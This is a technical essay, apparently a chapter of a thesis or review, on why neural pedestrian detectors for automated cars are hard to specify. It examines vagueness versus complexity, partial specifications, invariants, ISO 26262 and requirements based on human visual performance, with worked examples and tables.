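Lacking a specification rules out about half of testing and half of verification, by weight. Using an uninterpretable model hardly affects testing, because most tests need only inputs and outputs, but it rules out about three quarters of verification, which includes methods such as reading the code line by line.

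A neural pedestrian detector usually has neither a specification nor an interpretable model, and the table has no row for that combination. But any method that works without either would also work if one were available, so the detector's scores can't exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

The scores count methods but don't measure how many faults each method finds. If one of the remaining tests catches most of the dangerous errors, losing half the list may matter little. The weight of 2 for "highly recommended" is a convention, and so is treating each method as either usable or not, since a partial specification might make a method half usable. The list has only about 15 verification methods, so changing one judgement could move a score by roughly 0.07. ISO has since replaced the 2011 edition.

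Some of the loss also has nothing to do with specification. Salay and colleagues' 2017 paper examined 34 methods for single software units and found that about 40% didn't apply to learned components at all. Many of these were written for ordinary program code. For example, the rule against using one variable name for two things doesn't apply to a network because a network has no variable names.

### Complexity or vagueness

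The premise that rules only partly capture human categories could be true because a category has a definite boundary that is too complex to write down, or because ordinary usage has not fixed a boundary at all.

Either of these reasons can hold without the other. No short rule determines which addresses share a postcode, but every address has one, so anyone can specify the boundary with the full list. By contrast, kerb height is a single number, so a rule for drivable kerbs would fit on one line, but usage doesn't determine what height the rule should use.

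Spanfelner and colleagues lean towards complexity as the explanation. They write that in an underspecified model, a relation exists for all elements, but "due to complexity only samples are available". This assumes that every object has a correct class and that engineers lack only the full list. But they also say that models are often insufficient when they have to capture everyday expressions such as "dangerous situation", and many situations are neither clearly dangerous nor clearly safe. They don't separate the problem of an incomplete list from the problem of unclear cases. Salay and Czarnecki call "pedestrian" unspecifiable because nobody knows the full set of necessary and sufficient conditions, which could be due to either problem.

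Complexity alone doesn't prevent anyone from stating the right answer. A requirement that a program return the length of the shortest route between two addresses fixes one correct output for every pair, without saying how to find it. "Report a pedestrian if and only if there is one" does the same for every clear case. Complexity does prevent engineers from turning that sentence into rules about pixels that they could check one at a time. Vagueness affects the sentence itself, which doesn't specify an output for a borderline figure.

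More data helps with complexity but not with vagueness. A detector that has seen few people in long raincoats will probably do better after seeing a thousand, but annotators' doubts about borderline figures carry over to the new images. Suppose that 2% of figures are borderline, annotators split 60 to 40 on each of them, and the detector always gives the majority's answer. It will then disagree with 40% of the labels on borderline figures, or 0.8% of all labels. Even if its error rate on clear figures halves whenever the team quadruples the training data, that 0.8% will remain.

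| Figures in the training set | Errors on clear figures, as a share of all figures | Disagreements on borderline figures, as a share of all figures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.92% | 0.80% | 4.72% |
| 400,000 | 1.96% | 0.80% | 2.76% |
| 1,600,000 | 0.98% | 0.80% | 1.78% |
| 6,400,000 | 0.49% | 0.80% | 1.29% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The team could remove most of the 0.80% by deciding how to treat the borderline cases and relabelling them, which might take an afternoon meeting and some weeks of annotation. The detector would still miss unambiguous pedestrians in poor light.

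Early in a project, errors on clear figures are by far the larger problem, so complexity deserves most of the attention. As the detector improves, vagueness accounts for a larger share of the total. That share is more than half in the last row, where a team that keeps buying images is spending money on the smaller part of the problem.

Banks and Ashmore's example involves both missing information and a vague category, though they discuss only the first. A network has to classify an unmanned aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. A very smooth landing on wet ground can produce nearly the same sensor readings as flight, so they suggest adding another sensor, which is a sensible remedy for missing information. But if the aircraft touches down, bounces and rolls, it may be unclear when "landing" becomes "landed", and adding sensors will not remove that ambiguity. The team has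 to choose a moment, perhaps when the wheels have been on the ground for two seconds.

On the epistemic view, more data wouldn't help with vagueness, even though vagueness might look like an extreme kind of complexity, because a network can't learn an answer from labels if no annotator can know it.

### Specifying the vehicle instead

One reply to the argument is that nobody needs to specify the detector. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct against mathematical statements. They concede that specifying a perception component may be impossible, and propose to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. Their example is that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from any object. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, writes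 a version of this as

G (dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ)

where G means "at all times", the ego vehicle is the car itself, the env object is something in its surroundings, and Δ is the minimum distance. The formula doesn't mention the inputs or outputs of the neural network, and it doesn't contain the word "pedestrian".

This approach shows which errors matter. Seshia gives two examples of misclassification from a simulated emergency-braking system, one of no concern and the other a hazard. A miss rate counts both equally. The approach also handles many borderline cases, since the car has to keep its distance from the man getting out of the taxi however he is classified.

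But category words tend to return once someone chooses Δ. A single value safe for passing a child would stop the car from parking beside a wall. Britain's Highway Code asks drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and at least 2 metres when passing someone walking in the road. A car that follows both rules has to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians or else leave everyone 2 metres, which is a good solution where the road is wide enough. Distance also doesn't cover everything people expect of a car. At a crossing it should give way to someone about to step out, so it has to recognise a person who is still some distance away.

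Vehicle-level goals can also be vague. Spanfelner and colleagues use "Unintended activation of the emergency brake", which describes what the vehicle does, to show how much interpretation such a goal needs.

*Trustworthy AI* (2020) also raises the question of what anyone can assert about the learned component when the property applies to the whole car. This matters commercially because a supplier who sells a detector doesn't control the brakes and can't promise a stopping distance. Seshia and colleagues agree that a specification for the component is useful for testing it, but think a "likely specification", inferred from the system's behaviour, could be enough. A likely specification may well be enough for finding faults, but it would be a weak basis for a contract, since one inferred from the component's own behaviour may reproduce its mistakes.

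### Objects instead of pedestrians

Salay and Czarnecki apply their idea of detecting obstacles instead of pedestrians in a design they call a safety envelope. A programmed component separates objects from non-objects, while a learned pedestrian detector runs beside it. Only the programmed component is responsible for safety, and the learned one can improve the car's behaviour within the limits the programmed one sets. They say that "objects vs. non-objects" may be completely specifiable. But plastic bags, long grass and steam are as hard to classify under "object" as under "obstacle".

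A laser scanner can receive echoes from a dense cloud of steam above a manhole cover, while radar mostly passes through it. Even knowing exactly what is there doesn't settle whether a cloud of water droplets is an object. If it counts as one, the car brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind may hit it. Otherwise, someone has to specify how thick a cloud of droplets, smoke or blowing sand must be before it counts.

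A drifting plastic bag is clearly an object, so the requirement is unambiguous about it. But the requirement fails the criterion of correctness, because nobody needs the car to brake for an empty bag.

The kerb argument applies to tall grass too, since no single centimetre of growth seems to turn ground into an object. Grass can also hide a child or a rock, so the best response may depend on what could be in it.

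An engineer could replace "object" with a more physical description, such as "any solid body heavier than half a kilogram that stands more than 10 centimetres above the road". This excludes the steam, the bag and most of the grass. It also excludes a kitten, which some people would want the car to avoid, but at least everyone can see what the requirement leaves out.

The definition also has the other problem, because no sensor on the car measures weight. The software has to infer weight and solidity from echoes, and it can get them wrong, as Spanfelner et al.'s examples of drink cans and gully covers show. They consider it impossible to match real traffic scenes completely to radar echoes, because the scenes vary without limit. The system they describe detects vehicles rather than objects in general, but an object detector that brakes for a gully cover has made the same mistake. Programming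 a component instead of training it makes its rules readable, but does not make them complete.

The object-only requirement is still useful because its borderline cases are mostly steam and vegetation rather than people, and a wrong decision about steam or vegetation is less likely to kill somebody. A wheelchair user, a toddler and a man halfway out of a taxi are all solid bodies well above any reasonable limit.

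### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) examine the semantic gap between what people implicitly want from a system and its explicit specification, which the AMLAS guidance also mentions. They attribute the gap to the complexity and unpredictability of the system's surroundings, the same qualities in the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. When a car takes over decisions from its driver, someone has to specify in advance what it should do, even in strange scenes that a human driver could interpret without a specification.

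They think machine learning moves the problem without solving it. A network may give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian, then give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign in the next frame, which looks the same to a person. The developers no longer have to write down what a pedestrian looks like, but they have to show that what the network has learned matches what they meant by "pedestrian".

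Two of the three causes are kinds of complexity, and later work also emphasizes complexity. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) traces uncertainty in safety assurance to it, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes ISO 21448's allowance for incomplete requirements to the complexity of public roads. *Safe AI* (2022) comes closer to discussing vagueness when it mentions decisions that call for "non-specifiable properties such as human intuition or ethical judgement". It adds that semantic gaps make it harder to define acceptance criteria.

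The idea of a gap between intention and specification also assumes that the writer had an intention. This is true of detecting a person in a dark coat, which everyone involved wants the car to do. But the writer may never have intended anything about whether a scooter rider counts as a pedestrian, and in that case there is no gap between intention and specification on that question.

One of the remedies that Burton and colleagues report helps with both problems. Developers limit the system to certain stretches of highway in suitable weather, or to mapped parts of a city. This reduces the variety of scenes the detector has to handle, and on a motorway it also excludes most scooter riders and people pushing bicycles. However, it also limits what the car can do.

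Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts by accepting that complete specification is infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. He replaces it with what he calls a safety contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A stands for assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the vehicle, M(i) is the system's output for the input i, and G is a guarantee that the output must meet whenever the assumptions hold. The guarantee can allow some error, such as a box slightly out of place.

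Nobody can prove this for every image, so Burton asks for evidence that violations are rare enough. The measured failure rate is the fraction of test inputs satisfying A that violate G. He explains failures as a chain of causes. For example, a shortage of suitable training data leaves an insufficiency in the model. An input that exposes the insufficiency, called a triggering condition, then produces a wrong output. If later checks don't catch the output, the system may do something unsafe. A team can intervene at any of these points by collecting better data, testing for the weakness or adding a check that runs while the car is driving.

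The chain suits errors that come from complexity, where everyone can recognise a wrong output afterwards. But a tester can calculate the failure rate only if each image either meets or violates the guarantee G. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial to serve as a guarantee, and that somebody must first define which characteristics make something a pedestrian, the distance, how much of the person may be hidden and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Engineers can derive the last three from the car's speed and brakes, but they can't derive whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian that way. Until somebody decides, an image in which the detector misses a scooter rider neither meets nor violates G.

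## What a partial specification contains

A team can specify much of what its detector must do without deciding whether a scooter rider counts as a pedestrian. For example, the detector must report an adult standing in the middle of the lane and must not report a bus as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call such a constraint a partial specification. It is a statement in a formal language that every input-output pair must satisfy, though it may leave some outputs open.

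### The definition

Training produces a function *F* that assigns an output to every input. A specification of *F* has a precondition, which concerns the input, and a postcondition, which concerns the input together with its output. *F* meets the specification if

for every input I: I ⊨ pre ⇒ (I, F(I)) ⊨ post

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⇒ means "implies". Burton's safety contract has the same form, with his assumptions as the precondition and his guarantee as the postcondition.

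A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification can allow several, but it must allow at least one, because no detector could meet a specification that ruled out every answer. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives an example for a classifier with five classes. If an image contains something metallic and wheels but no ears, the classifier must answer "truck" or "car", which rules out the other three classes.

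Some safety work in effect assumes a complete specification. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, treats a perception task as a function that gives the "ground truth" for every input. Nobody has written this function down, and it has to include an answer for the man halfway out of his taxi.

### Two conditions for a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki apply the definition to a classifier that answers yes or no to whether an image shows a pedestrian. A sufficient condition forces the answer "yes", and a necessary condition forces the answer "no" on anything that fails it:

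I ⊨ C_suf ⇒ F(I) = yes

F(I) = yes ⇒ I ⊨ C_nec

Their sufficient condition, Ped1, is that the object is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. Their necessary condition is the height limit of 8 feet. Both conditions describe a single object, but the classifier takes a whole image, so it is easiest to imagine images with one object each.

| What the image shows | Meets Ped1 | Under 8 feet | Answers the conditions allow | Answer most people would give |
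|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing at the kerb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Double-decker bus | No | No | No | No |
| Wheelchair user | No | Yes | Yes or no | Yes |
| Parked car | No | Yes | Yes or no | No |
| Man halfway out of a taxi | No | Yes | Yes or no | Undecided |
| Shop mannequin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person on stilts | Yes | No | None | Yes |

The two conditions work as intended on the adult and the bus. Salay and Czarnecki leave the cases that neither condition settles to training examples. Most of these cases are clear to everyone, but no one has written a rule for them, so a detector that ignored every wheelchair user or took every parked car for a pedestrian would comply with both conditions. The man getting out of the taxi also falls in this group, but his case is borderline because no one has decided whether he counts as a pedestrian.

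The mannequin meets Ped1, so the specification requires the wrong answer. The person on stilts is a worse case, because no answer for this image satisfies both conditions. Ped1 requires "yes" because he is standing and has all the listed parts, but the height condition requires "no". The two conditions therefore don't form a partial specification by Salay and Czarnecki's own definition.

To avoid this, everything that meets the sufficient condition must also meet the necessary one. Adding "under 8 feet tall" to Ped1 would fix the logic, but the detector would then have to output "no" for the living person on stilts in the road. Raising the limit to 12 feet seems better. Tall vans would return to the open region, where the detector can still learn about them from examples, and height would no longer rule out the person on stilts.

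### What "with high likelihood" concedes

Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the two conditions hold with high likelihood, but the formula begins with "for every input" and allows no exceptions. This weaker claim turns the two logical conditions into rules of thumb. How much that matters depends on how engineers use them.

One design in their report uses the height rule as a fallback. When the learned detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. Most mistakes in this design make the car too cautious around objects such as bins or bushes. A person on stilts is an exception, because the rule rejects them for being too tall even though the detector has detected them.

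A second design, the gated architecture, gives the rules more control because a programmed component classifies whatever the partial specification covers and passes only the remaining images to the learned model. Salay and Czarnecki justify this by calling the partial specification "guaranteed to be reliable when it is applicable", which is hard to reconcile with "high likelihood". With this design, the car would treat every mannequin as a pedestrian. If the height rule ran before Ped1, the learned model would never receive the image of the person on stilts, even if it would have recognised him.

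A writer could include the likelihood in the statement, for instance by claiming that at least 99.9% of the figures that meet Ped1 in the ODD are pedestrians. Someone could check this by sampling, but the claim is about streets rather than the detector, and it can't show that any particular output is wrong.

### Invariants and equivariants

Other constraints compare the detector's answers to two related inputs. Let *g* be a change to the input and *g′* a change to the output. The pair is an equivariant of *F* if

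for every input I: F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

Salay and Czarnecki's example is a program that lowers the resolution of an image. Rotating the image 90° clockwise before running the program gives the same result as rotating the output afterwards. For a detector that draws boxes, shifting the image ten pixels to the right should shift the boxes ten pixels to the right.

An invariant is the special case in which the output doesn't change:

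for every input I: F(g(I)) = F(I)

For example, the answer to whether an image shows a pedestrian shouldn't change if you move the image's contents one pixel to the right, add snow or change the season.

Invariants are useful for vague categories because a tester can check them without knowing the right answer. If the detector classifies the man at the taxi as a pedestrian in sunshine but not in light snow, it has broken the invariant, even though nobody can say which answer was wrong. The invariant is close to what Fine calls a penumbral connection, since a sensible boundary for "pedestrian" wouldn't depend on the weather.

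Invariants are weak on their own, because a detector that never reports anyone satisfies all the invariants above. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) observes that most of the literature on testing neural networks concerns robustness of this kind, and argues that a correct component has to meet further conditions.

The pixel-shifting invariant is also false as written. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, 1,920 one-pixel shifts push everything out of the frame. If we applied the invariant once for each shift, we would have to conclude, as in the kerb argument, that the empty image still shows a pedestrian. For shifts, the writer can set a natural limit by requiring the whole figure to stay in the frame. A limit for snow is harder to set, because snow can thicken flake by flake until it hides the person. Someone has to choose that limit, and *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your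 System* (2022) bases it on human vision.

Even modest changes to an image can cause trained models to fail. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) describes tests of CLIP and BLIP, two models that relate images to text. Scaling alone produced a violation rate of 38.1% in BLIP when a search algorithm chose the changes, compared with 2.9% when they were random. The search is designed to find failures, so the higher figure doesn't estimate how often BLIP would fail in ordinary use. Underwater images are also very different from street images.

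### Heights, outlines and surroundings

Salay and Czarnecki list three further kinds of constraint, including probabilistic and pattern-based ones. A probabilistic constraint applies to a set of cases, for example by specifying the distribution of pedestrians' heights. A training set with almost nobody shorter than 1.3 metres probably lacks children, even though no single image is wrong. A pattern-based constraint might be an outline that every pedestrian's image must fit.

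Contextual constraints use the surroundings, for example by limiting how far a pedestrian can be from the road or by excluding figures in shop windows. The window rule gives the right answer for the mannequin but contradicts Ped1, which still requires "yes", so the writer has to add the exception to Ped1 as well. A mannequin on the pavement outside the shop is still misclassified. The checking software also needs a description of the whole scene, including which parts are shop windows, and "shop window" is an everyday noun like "pedestrian".

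### Where developers can use the constraints

Salay and Czarnecki see five uses for a partial specification.

- In preparing data, developers can look for labels that break a constraint. They can also generate new examples, such as snowy copies of existing images.
- In choosing a model, they can prefer one whose structure suits an invariant. A convolutional network applies the same pattern-matching to every part of an image, which suits a task where position shouldn't matter.
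- In training, they can add a penalty for broken constraints to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce.
- In verification, they can check the trained model against the constraints.
- In operation, a monitor can compare each output with the constraints and trigger a safe response when one fails.

The last use is limited in practice because, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, the car has no ground truth to check its outputs against while it drives. A monitor can only check constraints that involve the outputs themselves or something another sensor measures. For example, a laser scanner could establish that a reported pedestrian is 5 metres tall, but not that a figure at the roadside is alive. An alarm may also be due to a faulty constraint. A monitor with the 8-foot rule would report an error each time the detector correctly recognised someone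 on stilts.

Ordinary specification languages suit programs better than pixels, so Salay and Czarnecki accept other notations that have four properties. The notation must be abstract, so that a short expression can cover a large or infinite set of cases. It must have a formally defined meaning. People must be able to understand the limits of the set it describes. Software must be able to draw inferences from it, which would be enough to find the contradiction about stilts before anyone built the detector.

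A training set lacks the necessary abstraction, and a trained network is too opaque for people to see its limits. An English definition may be useful to annotators, but it has no formal meaning. "Under 8 feet tall" does well on all four criteria. Ped1 does less well because of the grounding problem: its symbols have an exact meaning only if "leg" and "torso" do.

### The adapted clause of ISO 26262

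ISO 26262 requires software safety requirements for each software function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. Salay and Czarnecki keep this clause and add that the requirements for a learned component must include both the strongest partial behavioural specification of each requirement and a specification of the data for training, validation and testing.

The clause applies only to outputs that affect safety. If a detector outputs both boxes and class names but only the boxes affect safety, Salay and Czarnecki would not demand the same rigour for the class names. A team whose vehicle brakes for every person, whatever the class, could therefore keep most arguments about what counts as a "pedestrian" out of the safety requirements.

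Here, "strongest" means leaving as little as possible for machine learning to define. It isn't clear how an auditor could confirm that no stronger specification exists, because an author can nearly always add another rule, even one that fixes the answer for a single image. The word also encourages authors to favour strength over correctness. Ped1 is strong because it forces an answer on every standing human figure, and that is why it gives the wrong answer for mannequins. A safer aim would be "the strongest specification that the team can justify for the whole ODD".

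The data set requirements must make up for what the behavioural part leaves open. Salay and Czarnecki ask that the data cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples where mistakes would be more dangerous. They borrow a technique from software testing, in which testers divide the inputs into groups that should behave alike and sample from every combination. A team might use three postures (standing, sitting, lying), three means of movement (on foot, wheelchair, kick scooter) and three levels of light, which gives 27 combinations. People rarely lie beside a scooter at night, but someone who does has probably just had an accident, so the team should collect more images of this case than its frequency would suggest.

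A companion clause requires reviewers to verify that the requirements achieve "adequate coverage of the input domain". "Adequate" is on INCOSE's list of vague terms, so INCOSE's rules would require rewriting this clause, which makes up for incomplete specifications. A table of the 27 combinations with a minimum number of images for each would be much easier to verify, though someone would still have to justify the choice of postures and numbers.

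### Collecting the attributes of "pedestrian"

The table of combinations also includes wheelchairs only if its author thinks of them. Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed a way to reduce this dependence in a four-page position paper, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (2019). They would extract a "universally accepted benchmark" for concepts such as "pedestrian" and use it to find gaps in data sets and trained models. They later reported finding that a commonly used pedestrian data set had no images of people in wheelchairs. Ped1 relies on the examples to cover wheelchair users, so a team that used Ped1 with that data set would not have covered them at all.

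In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) built a version of the benchmark automatically. They searched a collection of English-language books for terms that appear within a few words of "pedestrian" and found 1,329. They reduced these to 265, and then to 135 using a measure of similarity in meaning. They turned the useful ones into 57 short rules, such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and "pedestrian does jaywalking".

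They also ran software over 52,010 images from five public data sets to list relations between people and objects, such as a woman carrying a purse. The rules they derived varied greatly between data sets. CrowdHuman yielded 250 rules that appeared in none of the other four, EuroCity Persons 231, CityPersons nine and Caltech six. The researchers recognise that size may explain part of this, because the software also detected the most objects and relations in CrowdHuman and EuroCity Persons.

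Some of the rules are strange. The software chose the verb from the grammatical type of the noun, which produced "pedestrian has-a motorist". The image rules include a pedestrian riding a motorcycle, because the researchers counted anyone the software labelled a person as a potential pedestrian. They also criticise a dictionary definition, "person who travels by foot", for leaving out cyclists, although Czarnecki and Salay's definition deliberately excludes them. If researchers in the same field disagree about cyclists, a universally accepted benchmark looks unlikely.

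To check the rules, Barzamini and colleagues trained six classifiers on dictionaries and similar sources to recognise terms associated with "pedestrian". On average, the classifiers recognised about 72% of the extracted terms. But this measures only whether a term is related to pedestrians, and "motorist" is related even though a motorist is not a pedestrian.

"Pedestrian has-a wheelchair" means that some pedestrians use wheelchairs. This is neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, so the rule isn't a partial specification in Salay and Czarnecki's sense either. A detector that missed every wheelchair user would not violate it. The rule works well as a requirement on the data set, which shall then include pedestrians in wheelchairs. Barzamini and colleagues used their rules this way. They looked for rules that CityPersons lacked, found 2,797 images in the other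 data sets that illustrated them, and added those images to CityPersons.

They then trained detectors with and without the additions and compared their mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms. The figures below are for a detector with a Darknet-53 network.

| Training data | Score on test images | Score on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
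| With randomly chosen images added | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| With the same number of rule-based images added | 0.27 | 0.22 |

On the test images, adding random images produced five sixths of the improvement that adding rule-based images did. (The paper's text puts the gain from random images at about one point, or 0.01, which doesn't match its chart.) The remaining difference of 0.02 comes from single training runs and could easily be chance. The test may also favour the rule-based images, because 395 of the roughly 841 test images appear to come from the same selection as the additions. A better test would have measured the miss rate on wheelchair users, or on whatever else had been missing, because results for a rare group barely change an average over all pedestrians.

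### Checking constraints on trained models

Rules that relate one label to another avoid much of this trouble. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 logical constraints, covering 41 labels, to a set of driving videos. A typical constraint is that a traffic light can't be red and green at the same time. The researchers trained six models that were among the best at the time, and their predictions broke the constraints more than 90% of the time, according to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023). *ROAD-R* also showed how to build models that can't break the constraints.

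The requirements leave out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians don't always do so. Ped1 lacks this restraint. Even the human annotators assigned impossible combinations of labels, and *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) mentions vehicles labelled as both incoming and outgoing.

Constraints on labels concern only the outputs, so they need no definition of "leg", and a monitor can check them while the car is driving. Constraints that express penumbral connections, such as the rule that nobody is both a pedestrian and a cyclist, also hold in borderline cases, where it is unclear which category applies.

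Mozumder and colleagues tested rules that do refer to the image. They wrote 23 requirements of the form "If (precondition), then the component shall (postcondition)", using terms from a fixed glossary. For each requirement, they trained an image generator to produce pictures that satisfied the precondition, then checked whether the component's output satisfied the postcondition.

One requirement comes from a Virginia law against following another vehicle too closely. Under this requirement, the component shall not accelerate if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. "Too closely" is vague, so the researchers required less than the law does. They chose a distance that they considered too close on any reading of the phrase, or in Fine's terms, on every sharpening of it. They also forbade acceleration without demanding braking, so that anyone who broke the requirement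 would also break the law.

They don't quite succeed. One reading they mention is the two-second rule, and a car at 18 km/h covers 10 metres in two seconds. A car doing 10 km/h in a queue, 9 metres from the next one, is more than two seconds behind it and may lawfully speed up a little. Adding a minimum speed to the precondition would fix this.

The generated images exposed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements in the main experiment, but some of these failures came from the requirements or the image generator rather than the model being tested. A simulated driving model often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light. In the failing images the light was far down the road, so the researchers suggest adding "within 25 meters" to the requirement. Another requirement applied only if no vehicle was within 10 metres. All 30 failing images that the researchers inspected showed a vehicle within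 that distance, because the generator hadn't learned the distance. They note that people also find it difficult to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5 in a picture.

Their animal requirements closely resemble Ped1. One requires the classifier to choose one of 59 kinds of bird if "the single real animal" has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs. The word "real" excludes paintings, as "living" would exclude mannequins from Ped1. Three image classifiers satisfied this requirement and three similar ones in 93.7% to 99.5% of tests. The researchers used another neural network to decide which training pictures showed feathers. This avoids the grounding problem in practice, but makes the check only as reliable as that network.

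*RBT4DNN* therefore shows that people can test trained models against rules that contain everyday words, at least in a laboratory. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) takes a similar approach. It replaces formal proof with statistical checks of concepts such as "wheels" and uses the results to locate faults and monitor models in operation.

### Whether the constraints meet ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148

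Each constraint is a requirement, so the criteria for single requirements apply to it. The height rule is unambiguous and easy to verify for any one object, but it is incorrect for people on stilts. Ped1 is incorrect for mannequins and inconsistent with the height rule. Mozumder and colleagues' list contains a similar mistake. One rule forbids a car in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection, from steering left, but a car that obeyed it on a left-hand bend would leave the road.

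Any constraint that covers every possible image is hard to verify. Testers can find a violation, but passing tests only show that violations are rare in the sample, not the proof that IEEE's older definition of verifiability required. Constraints on labels are an exception, because developers can build a model that cannot break them.

The constraints that best meet the criteria also tend to require the least of the detector. A rule that no object is both a pedestrian and a car is clear, correct and enforceable, but a detector that never detects a pedestrian satisfies it. Rules that require detection have to refer to what is in the image, so they need the category words again. A partial specification can satisfy 29148 more easily than a complete one could, but mainly by not covering the difficult images.

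### Choice or omission

The formal definition doesn't distinguish between an output the author chose to leave open and one she forgot to specify. In both cases, the specification allows more than one answer.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies perception contracts to aircraft that land by camera. A contract explicitly assigns a set of acceptable outputs to each true state of the aircraft. The set must be wide enough for the learned component to stay within it and narrow enough for the aircraft to land safely. An error in the estimated position is then acceptable because the controller can cope with it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives the lack of specifications for learned modules as the reason such contracts are needed.

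A team could do the same with class names. For the woman pushing her bicycle, the specification would allow "pedestrian" or "cyclist" and record that the car brakes for both. For the wheelchair user, it would allow only "pedestrian", because nobody would defend leaving her label to the examples. For the scooter rider, the team would enter "to be defined" if the companies hadn't yet agreed. The ban on placeholders in 29148 would then apply to an undefined word as it does to a missing distance, and reviewers could count the entries still undefined. Unforeseen cases would have no entry, and the data set requirements wouldn't cover them by name either.

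## Human performance as the measure of correctness

Drivers recognise pedestrians without a definition of the word. Some researchers therefore suggest leaving "pedestrian" undefined and requiring a detector to perform as well as people. Testers would then have an oracle of a kind even for cases nobody foresaw, because they could show somebody the picture and ask whether it contains a pedestrian.

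### Changes that people don't notice

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues accepted that a learned component may be impossible to specify fully, partly because people have not agreed on a definition of "pedestrian". They proposed a partial specification, which requires that if a change to an image does not affect what people recognise in it, the change should not affect what the detector recognises either.

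A requirement based on human performance is an invariant with a limit taken from human vision. To write one, an engineer picks a kind of change that people cope with, such as noise, blur or fog, and expresses it as a mathematical operation with an adjustable strength. She then finds the greatest strength that people tolerate and states which outputs may change up to that strength. If the operation adds noise, for example, no output may change, so the detector must still find the same objects.

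In this first study, Hu and colleagues used a formula, not human participants, to estimate whether a person could see the noise. For one street photograph, the estimated limit was a noise variance of 0.067. They added much weaker noise, with a variance of 0.001, and ran the object detector YOLO v4. The detector misidentified a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the clean photograph. Both results break the invariant, although the second is an improvement.

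### Measuring what people tolerate

Two years later, four of the same researchers and two others tested people for *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They started with 50 image changes from existing software and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to find the 45 that could make driving or similar tasks dangerous. They kept the 31 whose strength can vary continuously and tested eight of them.

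The strength setting is a poor measure of how much a picture has suffered, because brightening a dark picture helps and brightening a bright one hurts. The researchers instead used VIF, a formula that estimates how much of the visual information survives. For an original picture x and an altered picture x′, the visual change is

Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that nothing useful is left. They set Δv to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

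About 2,000 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and answered "car" or "not car". Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. They did this separately for accuracy and for consistency, which is how often the answer for the altered picture matched the answer for the original.

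| Image change | Δv at which accuracy drops (t_c) | Δv at which consistency drops (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness.) These thresholds depend partly on the size of the experiment. With fewer answers, people's accuracy has to fall further before the drop is statistically significant, so a smaller study would tend to produce a wider range and a stricter requirement on the model.

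The thresholds go into two requirements. The first, correctness-preservation, is

m(f, f\*, P_tc) ≥ m(f, f\*, P)

where f is the model, f\* gives the right labels, P is the distribution of original pictures, P_tc is the distribution of altered pictures with Δv up to t_c, and m is a measure such as accuracy. The second, prediction-preservation, is

s(f, P_tp) ≥ s(f, P_ε)

where s is the share of pictures for which the model's answer survives the change, and P_ε contains pairs in which the picture has hardly changed. The second requirement needs no labels.

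Both formulas compare the model's results on changed pictures with its own results on the originals, and people determine only the range of changes. The researchers illustrate correctness-preservation with three photographs, of which the classifier ResNet50 gets only one right. It passes because it does no worse on brightened copies. A model can therefore satisfy the requirement while doing much worse than people, so a team would need a separate limit on errors in unchanged pictures.

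### Thirteen models and no passes

The researchers tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, which has very small pictures, the models' accuracy fell by 0.8 to 8 percentage points within the range that people tolerate. On ImageNet, which has ordinary photographs, it fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

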